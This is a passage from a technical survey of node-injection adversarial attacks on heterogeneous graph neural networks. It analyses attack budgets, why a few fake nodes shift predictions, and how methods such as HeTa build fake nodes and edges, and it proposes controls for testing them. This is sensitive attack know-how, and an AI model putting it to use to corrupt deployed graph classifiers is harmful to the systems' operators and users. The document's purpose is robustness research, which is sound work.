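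A more useful check is to compare degrees within each type and relation, and report the largest increase in any existing node's degree. Ma and colleagues partly address this by drawing each fake node's number of edges from the graph's own degree distribution. In a heterogeneous graph, that distribution should include only nodes of the same type as the fake node.

*Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) proposes measuring the change in degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree. This measure takes a lot of computation, and the paper uses it to evaluate attacks once they are finished, leaving its use as a constraint during the attack to future work. Neither degree assortativity nor the degree plots consider features, so a fake paper node with impossible word counts would pass both checks. Some attacks also try to keep neighbours' features similar,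 which matters mainly against defences that check for this.

### Budgets in recent attacks on ordinary graphs

The smallest budget in common use is one fake node with one edge for each target. *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) limits the attacker to one fake node per target, and Lan and Yuan allow one fake node with one edge in their main tests. On the Cora citation graph, their attack raised the misclassification rate of a graph convolutional network from 19.8% to 63.8%. One fake node with random features and connections raised it only to 23.7%.

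On PubMed, though, the random node alone raised the rate from 23.7% to 62.8%, and the full attack reached 88.8%. The same budget can tightly limit an attack on one graph but not on another, so a test should always include random injection with the same number of nodes and edges as the attack.

Liang and colleagues also allow only one edge per fake node, and emphasise how few edges their attack, SEGIA, needs. On a Reddit graph it used 2,001 edges, compared with 14,007 for a rival method. But it also used 2,001 fake nodes in a graph of 10,004, a node budget of 20%, and the budget was the same for the other two graphs in the comparison. Liang and colleagues have industrial networks in mind, where a fake node might be a rogue sensor. Registering one new sensor for every five real ones would be difficult to hide, so the number of edges is a poor measure of how hard the attack would be to carry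 out.

In separate tests without defences, Liang and colleagues used rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. SEGIA beat a multi-edge attack called QUAGIA on all three graphs at 1%, but on only one of them at 5%.

Ma and colleagues use the same three rates, this time for poisoning. Their fake nodes have as many edges as real ones on average, so 1% more nodes means about 2% more edges, because each edge counts towards the degree of two nodes. Applying these rules to ACM shows how different the budgets are:

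| Budget rule | Fake nodes on ACM | Fake edges on ACM |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 1% | 109 | 545 |
| Ma and colleagues, 1%, average degree of 50 | 109 | about 5,500 |
| Liang and colleagues, 20%, one edge each | 2,188 | 2,188 |
| Lan and Yuan, one node and one edge per test paper | about 2,118 | about 2,118 |

HeTa's budget is the smallest on both counts. The "one node per target" budget would add 19% to the graph if an attacker used it against every test paper at once, even though it sounds like the strictest.

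Larger budgets usually help the attacker, but with diminishing returns. *PEANUT* (2026), an attack that needs no surrogate model, grew stronger with its budget in most cases. Lan and Yuan found that damage rose with the number of nodes or edges and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues report that HeTa can work well on ACM with a small $K$, because the attacker chooses each neighbour carefully, or with a large $K$, because each fake node reaches more of the graph. Testing a single value of $K$ could miss either effect.

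The effect of a fake edge also depends on how many real edges the target has. Against two defended models, SEGIA reached misclassification rates of 73% to 84% on graphs averaging roughly 4 to 15 edges per node. On two Amazon product graphs averaging more than 30 edges per node, the rates were only 6% to 30%. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to dilution, since one fake neighbour among thirty contributes much less than one among four.

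## Why a few fake nodes can change many predictions

At a rate of 1%, an attack on ACM adds 109 fake nodes and 545 edges to a graph of nearly 11,000 nodes. These few additions can change many predictions because of how HGNNs combine information from neighbours. Metapath models turn one new edge into many new neighbours, and their attention weights never remove a neighbour completely. Nodes with few real neighbours have little to outweigh the fake ones. Different models also depend on the same relations, so an attack designed for one often harms another.

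### How one edge adds 63 neighbours

Zhang and colleagues call it perturbation enlargement when a model gives a new edge far more weight than its share of the target's edges. Their example adds a third author, a3, to the three-paper graph from earlier, in which p1 shares author a1 with p2 and author a2 with p3. a3 wrote 63 other papers, p4 to p66. The attacker adds one edge, from p1 to a3.

Paper p1 now has three authors, so a3 should account for about a third of the information that reaches it. A random walk along paper-author-paper (PAP) gives this result. The walk picks one of p1's three authors with equal probability, then one of that author's papers. It reaches a3 with probability 1/3. Since a3 now has 64 papers, including p1, the walk then ends at each of them with probability 1/64. The 63 unrelated papers together get

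$$63 \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{64} = \frac{63}{192} \approx 0.33.$$

HAN's set of neighbours for p1 now holds p1, p2, p3 and the 63 new papers, 66 in total. If all papers have the same features, each gets a weight of 1/66, and the new papers together get 63/66. MAGNN and GTN count paths instead. Three paths lead from p1 back to itself, one through each author. One path leads to p2, one to p3, and one to each of the 63 new papers. That makes 68 paths, so the new papers get 63/68 of the weight.

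In the random walk, a3's papers split a3's third, however many there are. The other models don't limit a3's papers to a fixed share, so the new papers' combined share keeps growing as more are added.

A fake author with an edge budget of $K = 5$ cannot have 63 other papers. Suppose it is linked to p1 and to four papers that share no other author with p1. Zhang and colleagues do not calculate this case, but the same method applies. In HAN, p1 has seven neighbours, four of them new. In MAGNN and GTN, it has nine paths, four of them to new papers. The random walk reaches a new paper with probability $4 \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{5} = \frac{4}{15}$.

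| New author of p1 | Share of p1's PAP weight in HAN | In MAGNN and GTN | In the random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing author with 63 other papers | 63/66 (95%) | 63/68 (93%) | 63/192 (33%) |
| Fake author with 4 other papers | 4/7 (57%) | 4/9 (44%) | 4/15 (27%) |

The edge budget weakens the effect but does not remove it. HAN still gives the four new papers more weight than p1 and its real neighbours combined, and about twice as much as the random walk does. Five papers is also a lot for an author on ACM. Zhao and colleagues found that the nodes connected to papers there had a 90th-percentile degree of only 3.

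These shares apply only within PAP. HAN also uses paper-subject-paper (PSP), which a fake author leaves unchanged. If the two metapaths had equal weight, the four new papers would make up 2/7 of p1's final representation. Zhang and colleagues observed this protection on ACM. When they attacked only paper-author edges, HAN was more robust with both metapaths than with PAP alone. On DBLP, all three metapaths they used pass through the author-paper relation, so such an attack can affect all of them. One added edge per target reduced HAN's Micro-F1 from 92.6 to 52.8 on ACM and from 94.2 to 33.2 on DBLP.

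### Fake authors and fake papers

A fake author with five papers makes all of them PAP neighbours of one another. Each paper gains up to four neighbours, so one fake node can disturb five predictions. In HAN, the misleading information comes entirely from the real papers, so the attacker only needs to choose papers from different fields. In MAGNN and the relation-based models, the fake author's own features matter too.

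The drawback is that somebody has to add the fake name to existing papers. A fake paper avoids this but has a different effect. Suppose the original three-paper graph, without a3, gains a fake paper that lists both a1 and a2. In HAN, the fake paper is one of p1's four neighbours and gets a weight of 1/4. In MAGNN and GTN, it accounts for two of six paths, or 1/3, and the random walk also gives 1/3. There is no enlargement here, because the fake paper is a single neighbour.

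A fake paper can reach many targets by listing a prolific author. One edge to an author with 64 papers makes the fake paper a PAP neighbour of all 64. But each of those papers already has at least 64 PAP neighbours, counting itself, so HAN gives the fake one a weight of at most 1/65 if features are equal. To affect each target more, an attacker could list authors with fewer papers, add several fake papers to the same author, or choose features that strongly affect the model. Even with the same budget, it makes a large difference whether the fake nodes are papers or authors.

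### What attacks with added edges found

The evidence for perturbation enlargement comes from attacks on existing nodes. In the main example, the 2022 test on ACM mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues added edges. A graph convolutional network (GCN) that ignores types lost about 3 points, while HAN, MAGNN and GTN lost an average of 28.

This comparison probably makes the GCN look more robust than it is. The attack takes its gradients from a metapath graph, so it is designed for models such as HAN, in which papers are direct neighbours of other papers. The type-blind GCN uses the original edges, and an attack designed for it might have done more damage.

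The weights in the toy graph also can't explain all the differences between the metapath models. With one added edge per target, HAN lost 39.8 points, MAGNN 21.5 and GTN 14.6. HAN should do slightly worse than the others, but the difference between 95% and 93% of the weight is too small to explain that gap. MAGNN and GTN have identical weights in the toy graph, yet with five added edges MAGNN scored 58.9 and GTN 30.2. This may be partly because MAGNN uses author features.

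Zhao and colleagues also found HAN the least robust of their models and blamed its metapath aggregation. Their results support this on two of three graphs. With one edge change per target, Micro-F1 fell as follows:

| Graph | HAN | HGT | SimpleHGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 91.2 to 16.2 | 92.2 to 79.4 | 90.2 to 65.4 |
| DBLP | 93.2 to 38.2 | 94.0 to 69.4 | 94.2 to 71.0 |
| IMDB | 59.0 to 27.6 | 61.0 to 25.2 | 59.8 to 28.0 |

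On IMDB, the two models without metapaths did no better than HAN. With five changes on ACM, SimpleHGN fell to 10.4, below HAN's 19.6. Aggregating over single edges seems to help against very small attacks on some graphs, but it is not a reliable defence.

Researchers also disagree about whether the attacker needs hubs, which are nodes with many edges. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks tend to connect targets to hubs. Zhao and colleagues measured how many of the nodes chosen by their own attack had a degree above the 90th percentile. They found 99.93% on ACM, 45.73% on IMDB and 18.63% on DBLP, and concluded that the attack had no clear preference for hubs.

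Their numbers suggest a weaker conclusion. Random choice would pick such nodes at most 10% of the time, so hubs were over-represented on all three graphs. Deleted edges could account for part of the excess, because any existing edge is more likely to end at a node with many edges.

A node's degree can also be a poor measure of how many neighbours a link to it adds. On DBLP, when the attacker links an author to another paper, the author gains hundreds of neighbours along the metapath author-paper-conference-paper-author, whichever paper the attacker chooses, because the paper's conference is a hub.

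An attacker may not need to look for hubs. In Blackknife, Gao and colleagues hid the degrees of all candidate nodes from the attacker, and the attack still changed most of HAN's correct predictions on ACM. But the attack swaps edges, so this result does not show the effect of only adding them.

None of these three attacks adds a node, so applying perturbation enlargement to fake nodes is an inference. It is a safe inference for the weights, because HAN collects metapath neighbours the same way whether an author is real or fake, so the 4/7 share follows from the model's definition. The edge attacks don't show how often a share of that size would change the prediction, particularly if the fake author has to change the predictions for five targets at once.

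### Why attention does not filter out the new neighbours

The calculations so far assume that all papers have the same features. In practice, HAN's attention could give the unrelated papers lower scores. But softmax turns every finite score into a positive weight, so every neighbour stays in the sum.

Suppose the $n$ real neighbours all score higher than the $m$ misleading ones, by the same gap $g$. The misleading neighbours' share of the weight is then

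$$\frac{m}{m + n e^{g}}.$$

With three real neighbours, this gives:

| Score gap $g$ | Share of 63 misleading papers | Share of 4 misleading papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 57% |
| 1 | 89% | 33% |
| 2 | 74% | 15% |
| 3 | 51% | 6% |

Real neighbours need a gap of about 3 to keep half of the weight against the hub, but a gap of 0.3 is enough against a fake author with five edges. Soft attention is therefore a much more serious weakness against hubs than against fake nodes limited to a few edges.

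Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with made-up attention values. The three real papers get 0.12, 0.08 and 0.09, while the 63 others together get 0.71. In an actual case from the ACM dataset, the attacker linked a wireless communication paper with six PAP neighbours to a data-mining researcher with 63 papers, and HAN gave positive weight to all 63.

A general result about attention is consistent with this. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if scores stay within fixed bounds, each item's weight must shrink in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of items $n$ grows. In one experiment, a model trained on sets of up to 16 items spread its attention more evenly as the sets got larger. A paper that suddenly gains 63 neighbours undergoes a similar change. However, the theorem is about large numbers of items, so it is of little use for predicting the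 effect of a fake author that adds four neighbours.

An attacker who injects fake papers can also choose their features, which edge attacks don't allow, and can look for features to which the trained model gives high attention scores. The gap $g$ could then be negative, with fake neighbours scoring higher than real ones. This is again an inference from how attention works, and the edge attacks don't test it.

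HAN's second attention stage can't correct the problem for a single target either, because it gives each metapath one weight for the whole graph. Zhang and colleagues' defence, RoHe, therefore sets the weights of the least trusted neighbours to zero in the first stage.

### Targets with few edges

As the SEGIA results suggested, a fake neighbour matters more when a node has few real ones. RGCN's averaging is the simplest example. A fake author added to a paper with one real author contributes half of the average, but only 1/11 if the paper has ten real authors.

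Wang and colleagues try to prove a more general version of this in *HeTa*. They start from their surrogate model and remove its nonlinear steps, which leaves

$$Z = \hat{A}^2 H W.$$

$Z$ holds the class scores. $H$ holds the features of all nodes, including the fake one, after projection into a common space, and $W$ holds learned weights. The matrix $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix of the attacked relation, with an added edge from each node to itself and each entry divided by the square roots of the degrees of the two nodes it joins. $\hat{A}$ is squared because the model has two layers.

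They then ask how quickly the attack loss changes as the edge between the fake node and a real node gets stronger. The answer has two terms. One contains the fake node's features, and the other contains the features of real nodes. Wang and colleagues drop the second term because, they argue, it does not involve the fake node. They simplify the first to a quantity proportional to

$$\lambda^{-3/2}\,(K+1)^{-1/2},$$

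where $\lambda$ is the real node's degree after the injection, including its edge to itself. For a node with one original edge, $\lambda$ is 3. For a node with ten, it is 12. Since $\lambda$ is four times larger for the second node, its gradient is eight times smaller.

This plausibly explains why low-degree nodes are easier to attack, but it does not prove that they are. The dropped term describes information that travels from one real node to another through the fake one. It exists only because of the fake node, although it does not contain that node's features. A fake author turns unrelated papers into PAP neighbours by the same route, so the argument leaves out perturbation enlargement. Wang and colleagues do not show that the term is small, and including it could change how nodes rank by exposure.

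The result also applies only to an approximation of the surrogate, because the nonlinear steps were removed, while the victim models include some with attention, such as HAN and HGT. The power of $-3/2$ is exact only when the fake node attaches directly to the node whose prediction is under attack. If a fake paper reaches a real paper through an author, the effect depends on the degrees of both the author and the real paper, raised to different powers.

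The gradient is also computed from an artificial starting point, in which the fake node is joined to every node of the connecting type although the formula sets its degree to $K$. It may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of the five edges that remain. Even a large gradient does not mean that a prediction will change, since that also depends on how confident the model was before the attack.

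Experiments on ordinary graphs show that nodes with fewer edges are easier to attack. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), attacks on the Cora citation graph caused nodes of degree 1 to be misclassified nearly 90% of the time on average, but nodes of degree 14 or 15 almost never. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) measured the smallest number of edge changes needed to alter each prediction on Cora and Citeseer, and found that this number rises with the node's degree.

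Two older studies found the same with fake nodes. Injection attacks in *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) lowered accuracy more on low-degree nodes. *Cluster Attack* (2021), which used four fake nodes with an edge budget of ten, succeeded less often against targets with more neighbours. *Cluster Attack* conjectures that dilution is again the reason.

The choice of targets can therefore change a test's result considerably. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* reports that attacks performed 9.8% worse on average when degree was a criterion for selecting targets than when targets were chosen at random. In a graph where most nodes have few edges, a random sample contains mostly easy targets, so it helps to report scores separately for low-degree and high-degree nodes.

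In a heterogeneous graph, a node's degree depends on how the model defines neighbours, so the same paper can be an easy target for one model and a difficult one for another. Suppose a paper's only author has written 61 papers. In RGCN, the paper has one neighbour in the paper-author relation, and a fake author would contribute half of the average. In HAN, it has 61 paper-author-paper (PAP) neighbours. A fake author with four other papers would add four more, which would supply only 4/65 of the weight, about 6%, if features are equal.

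This may explain a result from Wang and colleagues. A simplified version of HeTa that only connects fake nodes to low-degree nodes outperformed the full attack against three models on DBLP but had almost no effect on HAN. A DBLP author with only one paper has hundreds of neighbours through that paper's conference, so the author's degree is a poor indicator of how exposed HAN's prediction is.

### Models that depend on the same relations

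An attacker who doesn't know the victim model can still find a good place to attack if most models rely on the same edges. Wang and colleagues tested this on ACM by removing one relation at a time and measuring how much the performance of several HGNNs dropped. Removing author-paper edges lowered performance by up to 23.6%, while removing paper-term edges lowered it by at most 2.8%. The drop for paper-subject edges was in between, and the order was the same for all the models.

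Without access to the victim model, HeTa's surrogate learns one weight for each relation, and these weights also rank author-paper above paper-term. This shared dependence on the same relations may help explain why Li and colleagues' attacks lost fairly little strength when the attacker had to use a surrogate.

It also makes the budget more powerful than it looks. The 545 fake edges are about 0.2% of all edges in ACM, but an attacker who puts them all between papers and authors increases the number of edges in that relation by about 5.5%. This estimate uses Zhao and colleagues' count of about 10,000 paper-author edges in their version of the graph.

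However, the removal test gives only indirect evidence of how an injection attack would affect a model. Deleting a relation removes information, while fake nodes add misleading information and leave the real edges in place. A model might do well without paper-term edges because the papers' features already contain the same words, but still make mistakes when those edges connect a paper to the wrong terms.

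Some of the agreement between models may also come from how they are set up. HAN with PAP and PSP never uses paper-term edges, so removing them cannot affect it. A more direct test would be to inject the same number of fake nodes and edges into each relation separately and compare the damage. This would show whether fake nodes do the most harm in the relation that models depend on most.

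## Generating the fake nodes and their edges

A tester who injects fake nodes has to choose a surrogate model, a relation to attack, and each fake node's type, features and edges. HeTa uses a trained surrogate to make these choices. Two simpler procedures that need little or no training are a good place to start, because an elaborate attack is only interesting if it does more damage than they do.

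### Two simple controls

The random control uses the same budget as the attack but chooses edges at random. On ACM at a rate of 1%, a tester could create 109 fake authors, give each the features of a randomly chosen real author, and link each to five random papers. If the attack spreads its nodes over several relations, the control should have the same number in each. Scores vary with the random choices, so the tester repeats the procedure with several seeds and averages the results.

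Copying features from real nodes helps the control isolate the effect of the edges. Random features may have caused some of the damage from Lan and Yuan's random nodes on PubMed. The damage was similar for all four models they attacked, so the graph or the features probably mattered more than the model.

The low-degree control links fake nodes to the nodes with the fewest edges in the attacked relation. Many nodes share the lowest degree, so the tester should break ties at random and update the degrees after adding each fake node. Otherwise, the code may attach all 109 fake authors to the same five papers.

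This control works best when fake nodes connect directly to the nodes under attack, as fake authors do on ACM. A fake paper connects to real papers only through shared authors, so if it is linked to five authors with one real paper each, it reaches at most five real papers.

The low-degree version of HeTa, which Wang and colleagues call "Simple", still uses the surrogate to choose relations. At a 5% injection rate, it lowered Macro-F1 further than the full attack in 6 of 12 combinations of graph and model, three of them on DBLP. This is surprisingly good for a method that mostly counts edges, and is a reason to include it as a control in every test.

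### The surrogate and its relation weights

HeTa starts by training a surrogate on the clean graph. A learned linear map for each node type projects the features to vectors of the same length, which form the rows of $H^{(0)}$. Each layer then computes

$$H^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{r \in R} \mu_r \hat{A}_r H^{(l-1)}\Big), \qquad \sum_{r \in R} \mu_r = 1.$$

Here $\hat{A}_r$ is the degree-normalised adjacency matrix of relation $r$, including an edge from each node to itself. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The weight $\mu_r$ is a single number, whereas RGCN learns a full matrix for each relation. The weights start equal, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model.

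A small neural network then predicts the classes from $(1-\alpha)H^{(l)} + \alpha H^{(0)}$, so each node keeps part of its original vector. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 on DBLP and 0.3 on ACM and IMDB. They use three layers on DBLP and two on the others. After training, they freeze the surrogate and rank the relations by their weights $\mu_r$.

The ranking is not completely reliable. Because each $\hat{A}_r$ includes edges from nodes to themselves, a node with no other edges in a relation still receives its own features through it. A large weight may therefore partly reflect how useful a node's own features are. A tester can check the ranking by repeating the relation-removal test on the surrogate.

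An attacker seems able to build a useful surrogate with far fewer labels than the victim model's owner has. On ACM, Wang and colleagues trained the surrogate on 10% to 25% of the usual training nodes, and with 25% the attack was about as strong as with all of them.

### Choosing the relation

At each step, HeTa picks the relation with the largest weight, adds fake nodes there, and divides that relation's weight by a penalty $\beta$, which Wang and colleagues set to 1.8. The penalty is meant to keep HeTa from attacking the same relation twice in a row.

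Suppose three relations start with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

| Step | Weight of r1 | Weight of r2 | Weight of r3 | Relation attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | r1 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.100 | r1 |
| 3 | 0.185 | 0.300 | 0.100 | r2 |
| 4 | 0.185 | 0.167 | 0.100 | r1 |
| 5 | 0.103 | 0.167 | 0.100 | r2 |
| 6 | 0.103 | 0.093 | 0.100 | r1 |
| 7 | 0.057 | 0.093 | 0.100 | r3 |

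The first two steps both attack r1, because its weight is still the largest after one division. The penalty spreads the attack over the relations, but consecutive steps still attack the same relation whenever the largest weight is more than $\beta$ times the second largest.

After step 7, the largest weight is less than 1.8 times the smallest. From then on, dividing the largest weight always makes it the smallest, so the attack simply rotates through r2, r1 and r3. In the long run, relation $i$ gets only about

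$$\frac{\ln(\mu_i/\mu_j)}{\ln \beta}$$

more turns than relation $j$. For r1 and r3 this is about three turns, however long the attack runs.

The number of fake nodes added at each step therefore matters, and Wang and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their pseudocode, they call the number of steps a threshold for the total number of fake nodes, which suggests one node per step. In their main text, they say each step produces a set of fake nodes. With one node per step and the weights above, a budget of 109 nodes would put 38 in r1, 36 in r2 and 35 in r3, so the learned weights would hardly matter. Adding the same budget in seven equal batches would put about 62 nodes in r1.

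With $\beta = 1$, the weights never change and every fake node goes to the heaviest relation. Wang and colleagues found that the attack on ACM grew stronger as $\beta$ rose to 1.8, then weakened. Concentrating on the most important relation was not the best strategy, even though HeTa is built mainly on the importance of relations. They blame the later decline on spreading the attack too thinly. That explanation makes sense if each step adds a large batch, but with one node per step, values of 1.8 and 2.0 would give almost the same schedule.

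A tester can avoid the problem by fixing the number of fake nodes in each relation in advance. This also makes the relations easier to compare.

### The attack loss

HeTa needs a number that falls as the surrogate makes more mistakes. Its loss has two parts. Write $V_t$ for the test nodes, $y_v$ for the true class of node $v$, and $p_v(c)$ for the probability that the surrogate gives to class $c$. Then

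$$L_{\text{margin}} = \sum_{v \in V_t} \max\Big\{p_v(y_v) - \max_{c \neq y_v} p_v(c),\; 0\Big\},$$

$$L_{\text{log}} = \frac{1}{|V_t|}\sum_{v \in V_t} \max\big\{4 + \ln p_v(y_v),\; 0\big\}^2.$$

The attack minimises $L_{\text{margin}} + L_{\text{log}}$. The margin term, taken from Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack, measures the true class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class and becomes zero once the node is misclassified. Pushing that node further then no longer lowers this term, so the attack can concentrate on the others.

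The log term lowers the probability of the true class whether or not the prediction is wrong. Using $\ln p$ directly would be unstable, because its slope grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The smoothed version flattens out at $p = e^{-4}$, about 0.018.

If a paper has a probability of 0.50 for its true class and 0.30 for the next most likely class, its margin is 0.20 and its squared log value is 10.9. If the attack changes those probabilities to 0.35 and 0.40, the margin term becomes zero, but the squared log value is still 8.7.

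The log term is much smaller than these values make it look, because the margin term is a sum over all test nodes and the log term is an average. ACM has about 2,118 test papers, so each paper can add at most 1 to the margin term but less than 0.008 to the log term. If the code follows the published formulas, the log term has very little influence until the surrogate misclassifies most papers. A tester who wants both terms to matter can sum both or average both.

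In a grey-box test, both formulas should use the surrogate's own predictions instead of the true classes, as HGAttack does.

### The fake node's type and features

HeTa randomly picks one end of the relation as the fake node's type. The other end becomes the connecting type, which supplies the fake node's neighbours. In ACM's citation relation, both ends are papers, so a fake paper can link directly to its targets. A tester who wants realistic fake nodes should choose the fake node's type by hand.

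HeTa sets a fake node's initial features by averaging the feature vectors of all nodes of the type it will connect to, then sampling a point near that average. A fake author connected to papers would therefore start with features close to those of an average paper. Wang and colleagues do this to make the fake node less noticeable, but the fake author then resembles its neighbours instead of other authors. The method also requires both types to have vectors of the same length, as they do after projection.

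The victim model takes raw features, such as word counts, and applies its own projection, so it can't use a vector from the surrogate's projected space. The simplest solution is to generate the fake node's raw features directly, starting near the average for its node type.

A generator then adjusts the features to strengthen the attack:

$$x^{m} = f_{\tau}\big(x^{m-1} + x_{\text{nb}}^{m-1}\big)$$

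Here $x^m$ is the fake node's feature vector at step $m$, $x_{\text{nb}}$ combines the features of its neighbours, and $f_\tau$ is a three-layer neural network for node type $\tau$. The network's outputs can be any real numbers. If the graph's node features are word counts, the tester has to round the outputs and then recheck the surrogate's loss, because rounding can remove much of the effect.

### Choosing K neighbours

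HeTa first links the fake node to every node of the connecting type, then keeps only $K$ of these edges. It chooses them using the gradient of the simplified surrogate described earlier, which estimates how much the margin term would change if each edge became slightly stronger. An exact calculation would need a backward pass through the full surrogate for every fake node, whereas the computation for this estimate grows only linearly with the number of nodes.

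The selection rule keeps the $K$ edges whose gradients have the largest absolute values, which is odd for an attack that can only add edges. Adding an edge with a negative gradient lowers the margin term and helps the attack, while adding one with a positive gradient helps the surrogate classify correctly. Suppose three candidate edges have gradients of −0.9, +0.8 and −0.4, and $K$ is 2. Ranking by absolute value keeps the first two, even though the second works against the attack, whereas ranking from the most negative upwards keeps the first and third.

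A tester should compare both rules, because the second may well make HeTa stronger. If it does, the published scores understate its strength.

All $K$ edges also come from a single calculation, made while the fake node is still linked to everything. The five edges that are best individually may not form the best set of five. For example, they might all lead to papers by the same group of authors. Adding one edge at a time and recalculating after each would avoid this, but would take about $K$ times as much computation.

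Finally, the tester writes the new edges into the graph. The benchmark graphs store each relation in both directions, so the code has to add every fake edge in both directions too. If it adds only one, some models may receive no information from the fake node.

### What each part contributes

To test the edge selector, Wang and colleagues replaced it with random choices and kept the rest of HeTa. At a 1% rate, the full method did more damage than the random version to all four victim models on both ACM and IMDB, though they report these results only as charts. The low-degree results suggest that choosing neighbours carefully matters, but that gradients may not be the best way to choose them.

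There is no similar test of the feature generator, which makes another result hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained the generator on ACM, froze it, and used it to attack IMDB, retraining only the surrogate. The attack was almost as strong as one trained entirely on IMDB, and on RGCN and HGT the two were nearly equal in strength.

They conclude that the generator had learned something general about heterogeneous graphs. But the retrained surrogate still selected the relations and edges for IMDB, and these may account for most of the attack's success. If the generated features matter little, almost any generator would appear to transfer well. The method also assigns the old generators to the new node types at random, so a generator trained to produce paper nodes might produce actor nodes instead.

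A generator can be reused on a new graph only if that graph has no more node types than the original, so it can move from ACM, which has four, to IMDB, which has three, but not the reverse. The feature vectors must also have the same length on both graphs. HeTa's surrogate uses hidden vectors of length 64 on ACM and 256 on IMDB, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how the generator handles the difference.

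The following runs would separate the contributions:

| Run | Relation | Features | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | Fixed in advance | Copied from a real node | Random |
| HeTa with random edges | HeTa's schedule | HeTa's generator | Random |
| HeTa with low-degree edges | HeTa's schedule | HeTa's generator | Lowest degree first |
| HeTa with copied features | HeTa's schedule | Copied from a real node | Gradient |
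| Full HeTa | HeTa's schedule | HeTa's generator | Gradient |

Comparing the last two runs would show whether the generator matters. If their scores are similar, the transfer result is weak evidence of what the generator learned.

HeTa uses little enough time and memory to make these comparisons practical. It took 0.99 minutes and about 1.3 GB of memory on IMDB, and 1.21 minutes and about 1.6 GB on ACM. On Freebase, a knowledge-base graph with 43,954 nodes, it took 3.77 minutes and 6.1 GB. The Freebase attack reduced RGCN's F1 from 0.5774 to 0.2205 at a 1% rate.

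At the ACM speed, five versions with five seeds and three injection rates would take about an hour and a half. HGAttack takes much longer on DBLP, but the times are not comparable because it computes a separate change for each target, while HeTa produces one altered graph for all targets.

### What HeTa took from attacks on ordinary graphs

HeTa takes its gradient approximation from the Approximate Fast Gradient Sign Method (AFGSM), which Jihong Wang and colleagues published in 2020. AFGSM derives an approximate formula for a fake node's best edges and features to avoid a long search. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) point out that the formula is designed for graph convolutional networks and is hard to use with other models. It also cannot produce continuous features. HeTa can use the same idea because its surrogate closely resembles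 a graph convolutional network once the nonlinear steps are removed.

The approximation makes the attack weaker. Tao and colleagues instead treated the features and edges of each fake node as free variables and optimised them together against a surrogate. With one fake node and one edge per target, this caused 95% of nodes on the Citeseer citation graph to be misclassified, far more than AFGSM did. Direct optimisation has to be repeated for every target, so they also trained G-NIA, a model that generates the features first and uses them to guide the choice of edges. G-NIA was about 500 times faster. For a small benchmark, direct optimisation is useful for estimating how much damage a given budget could do.

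HeTa's loss takes its smoothed log term from TDGIA (Zou et al., 2021). TDGIA also attaches its fake nodes at weak points it finds in the graph's structure. Wang and colleagues cite it when they suggest that DBLP is vulnerable because many of its nodes have low degrees. HeTa has no explicit rule for finding such nodes and relies on the gradient to favour them. Its low-degree version is therefore closer to TDGIA in this respect than the full attack is.

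G2A2C uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) introduced it under the name GA2C. One network generates a fake node's features, a second adds edges one at a time, and a third predicts the total future reward. After each edge, the attack queries the victim model. The reward is the increase in the victim's loss, measured against the victim's own original prediction, with a bonus if the prediction changes. The attack doesn't need a surrogate model or true labels.

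HeTa also generates features first and then edges, but it uses gradients from a surrogate model instead of queries. Wang and colleagues use G2A2C as a baseline and find that it has little effect. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since G2A2C attacks one chosen node at a time and they had to extend it to a global attack.

The way G2A2C rounds features would solve HeTa's rounding problem. Ju and colleagues round each feature to 0 or 1 when they build the fake node, but let gradients pass through as if no rounding had happened, so the generator learns with realistic features from the start. An extra loss term keeps the number of ones close to a chosen budget.

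With typed edges, G2A2C would need to choose the fake node's type first and then exclude every neighbour that the schema forbids for that type. G2A2C also makes edges to the target's existing neighbours more likely. This works for a fake paper, which can link to the target paper's authors, but most of those neighbours would have the wrong type for a fake author.

### Newer methods, and what typed edges would require

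*JANUS* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) adds two requirements to reinforcement learning. The fake node's features must resemble those of real nodes near the target, and a discriminator, a network trained to tell real graphs from altered ones, must classify the altered graph as real. The generator also receives latent codes, extra inputs that the discriminator must recover from the altered graph. This is supposed to make the generator learn larger patterns instead of producing the same kind of node every time.

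JANUS measures resemblance with optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. The published formula has only one fake node to move and places no limit on how much can go to each real node, so the best choice is always the nearest one. The loss is therefore the squared distance to the nearest sampled neighbour. One of the paper's two stealth scores also measures the distance to the nearest real node, so JANUS's good result on that score is expected.

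Surprisingly, the two requirements made the attack stronger. On Citeseer, the full method caused the classifier to misclassify 66.9% of nodes, compared with 58.3% without the feature requirement, 52.6% without the discriminator and latent codes, and 43.2% with neither. Zhang, Pei and colleagues conclude that stealth helps an attack succeed. The extra losses may instead help by guiding a difficult search. The method's basic search seems weak, since without either requirement it did worse than G2A2C, which reached 50.3%.

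On a heterogeneous graph, JANUS would have to compare a fake paper with real papers, which it could find along metapaths, because the target's direct neighbours may have different types and features of a different length. JANUS also favours edges that form triangles, but an academic graph without citations has no triangles to imitate, because every edge joins a paper to a node of another type.

In GraphTextack, Ma and colleagues add fake nodes one at a time, finding each through an evolutionary search rather than with gradients or reinforcement learning. The search starts with a population of random candidates, each consisting of a list of edges and a class from which to sample features. It keeps the best candidates, combines pairs of them by joining the beginning of one edge list to the end of the other, and randomly changes some of the results.

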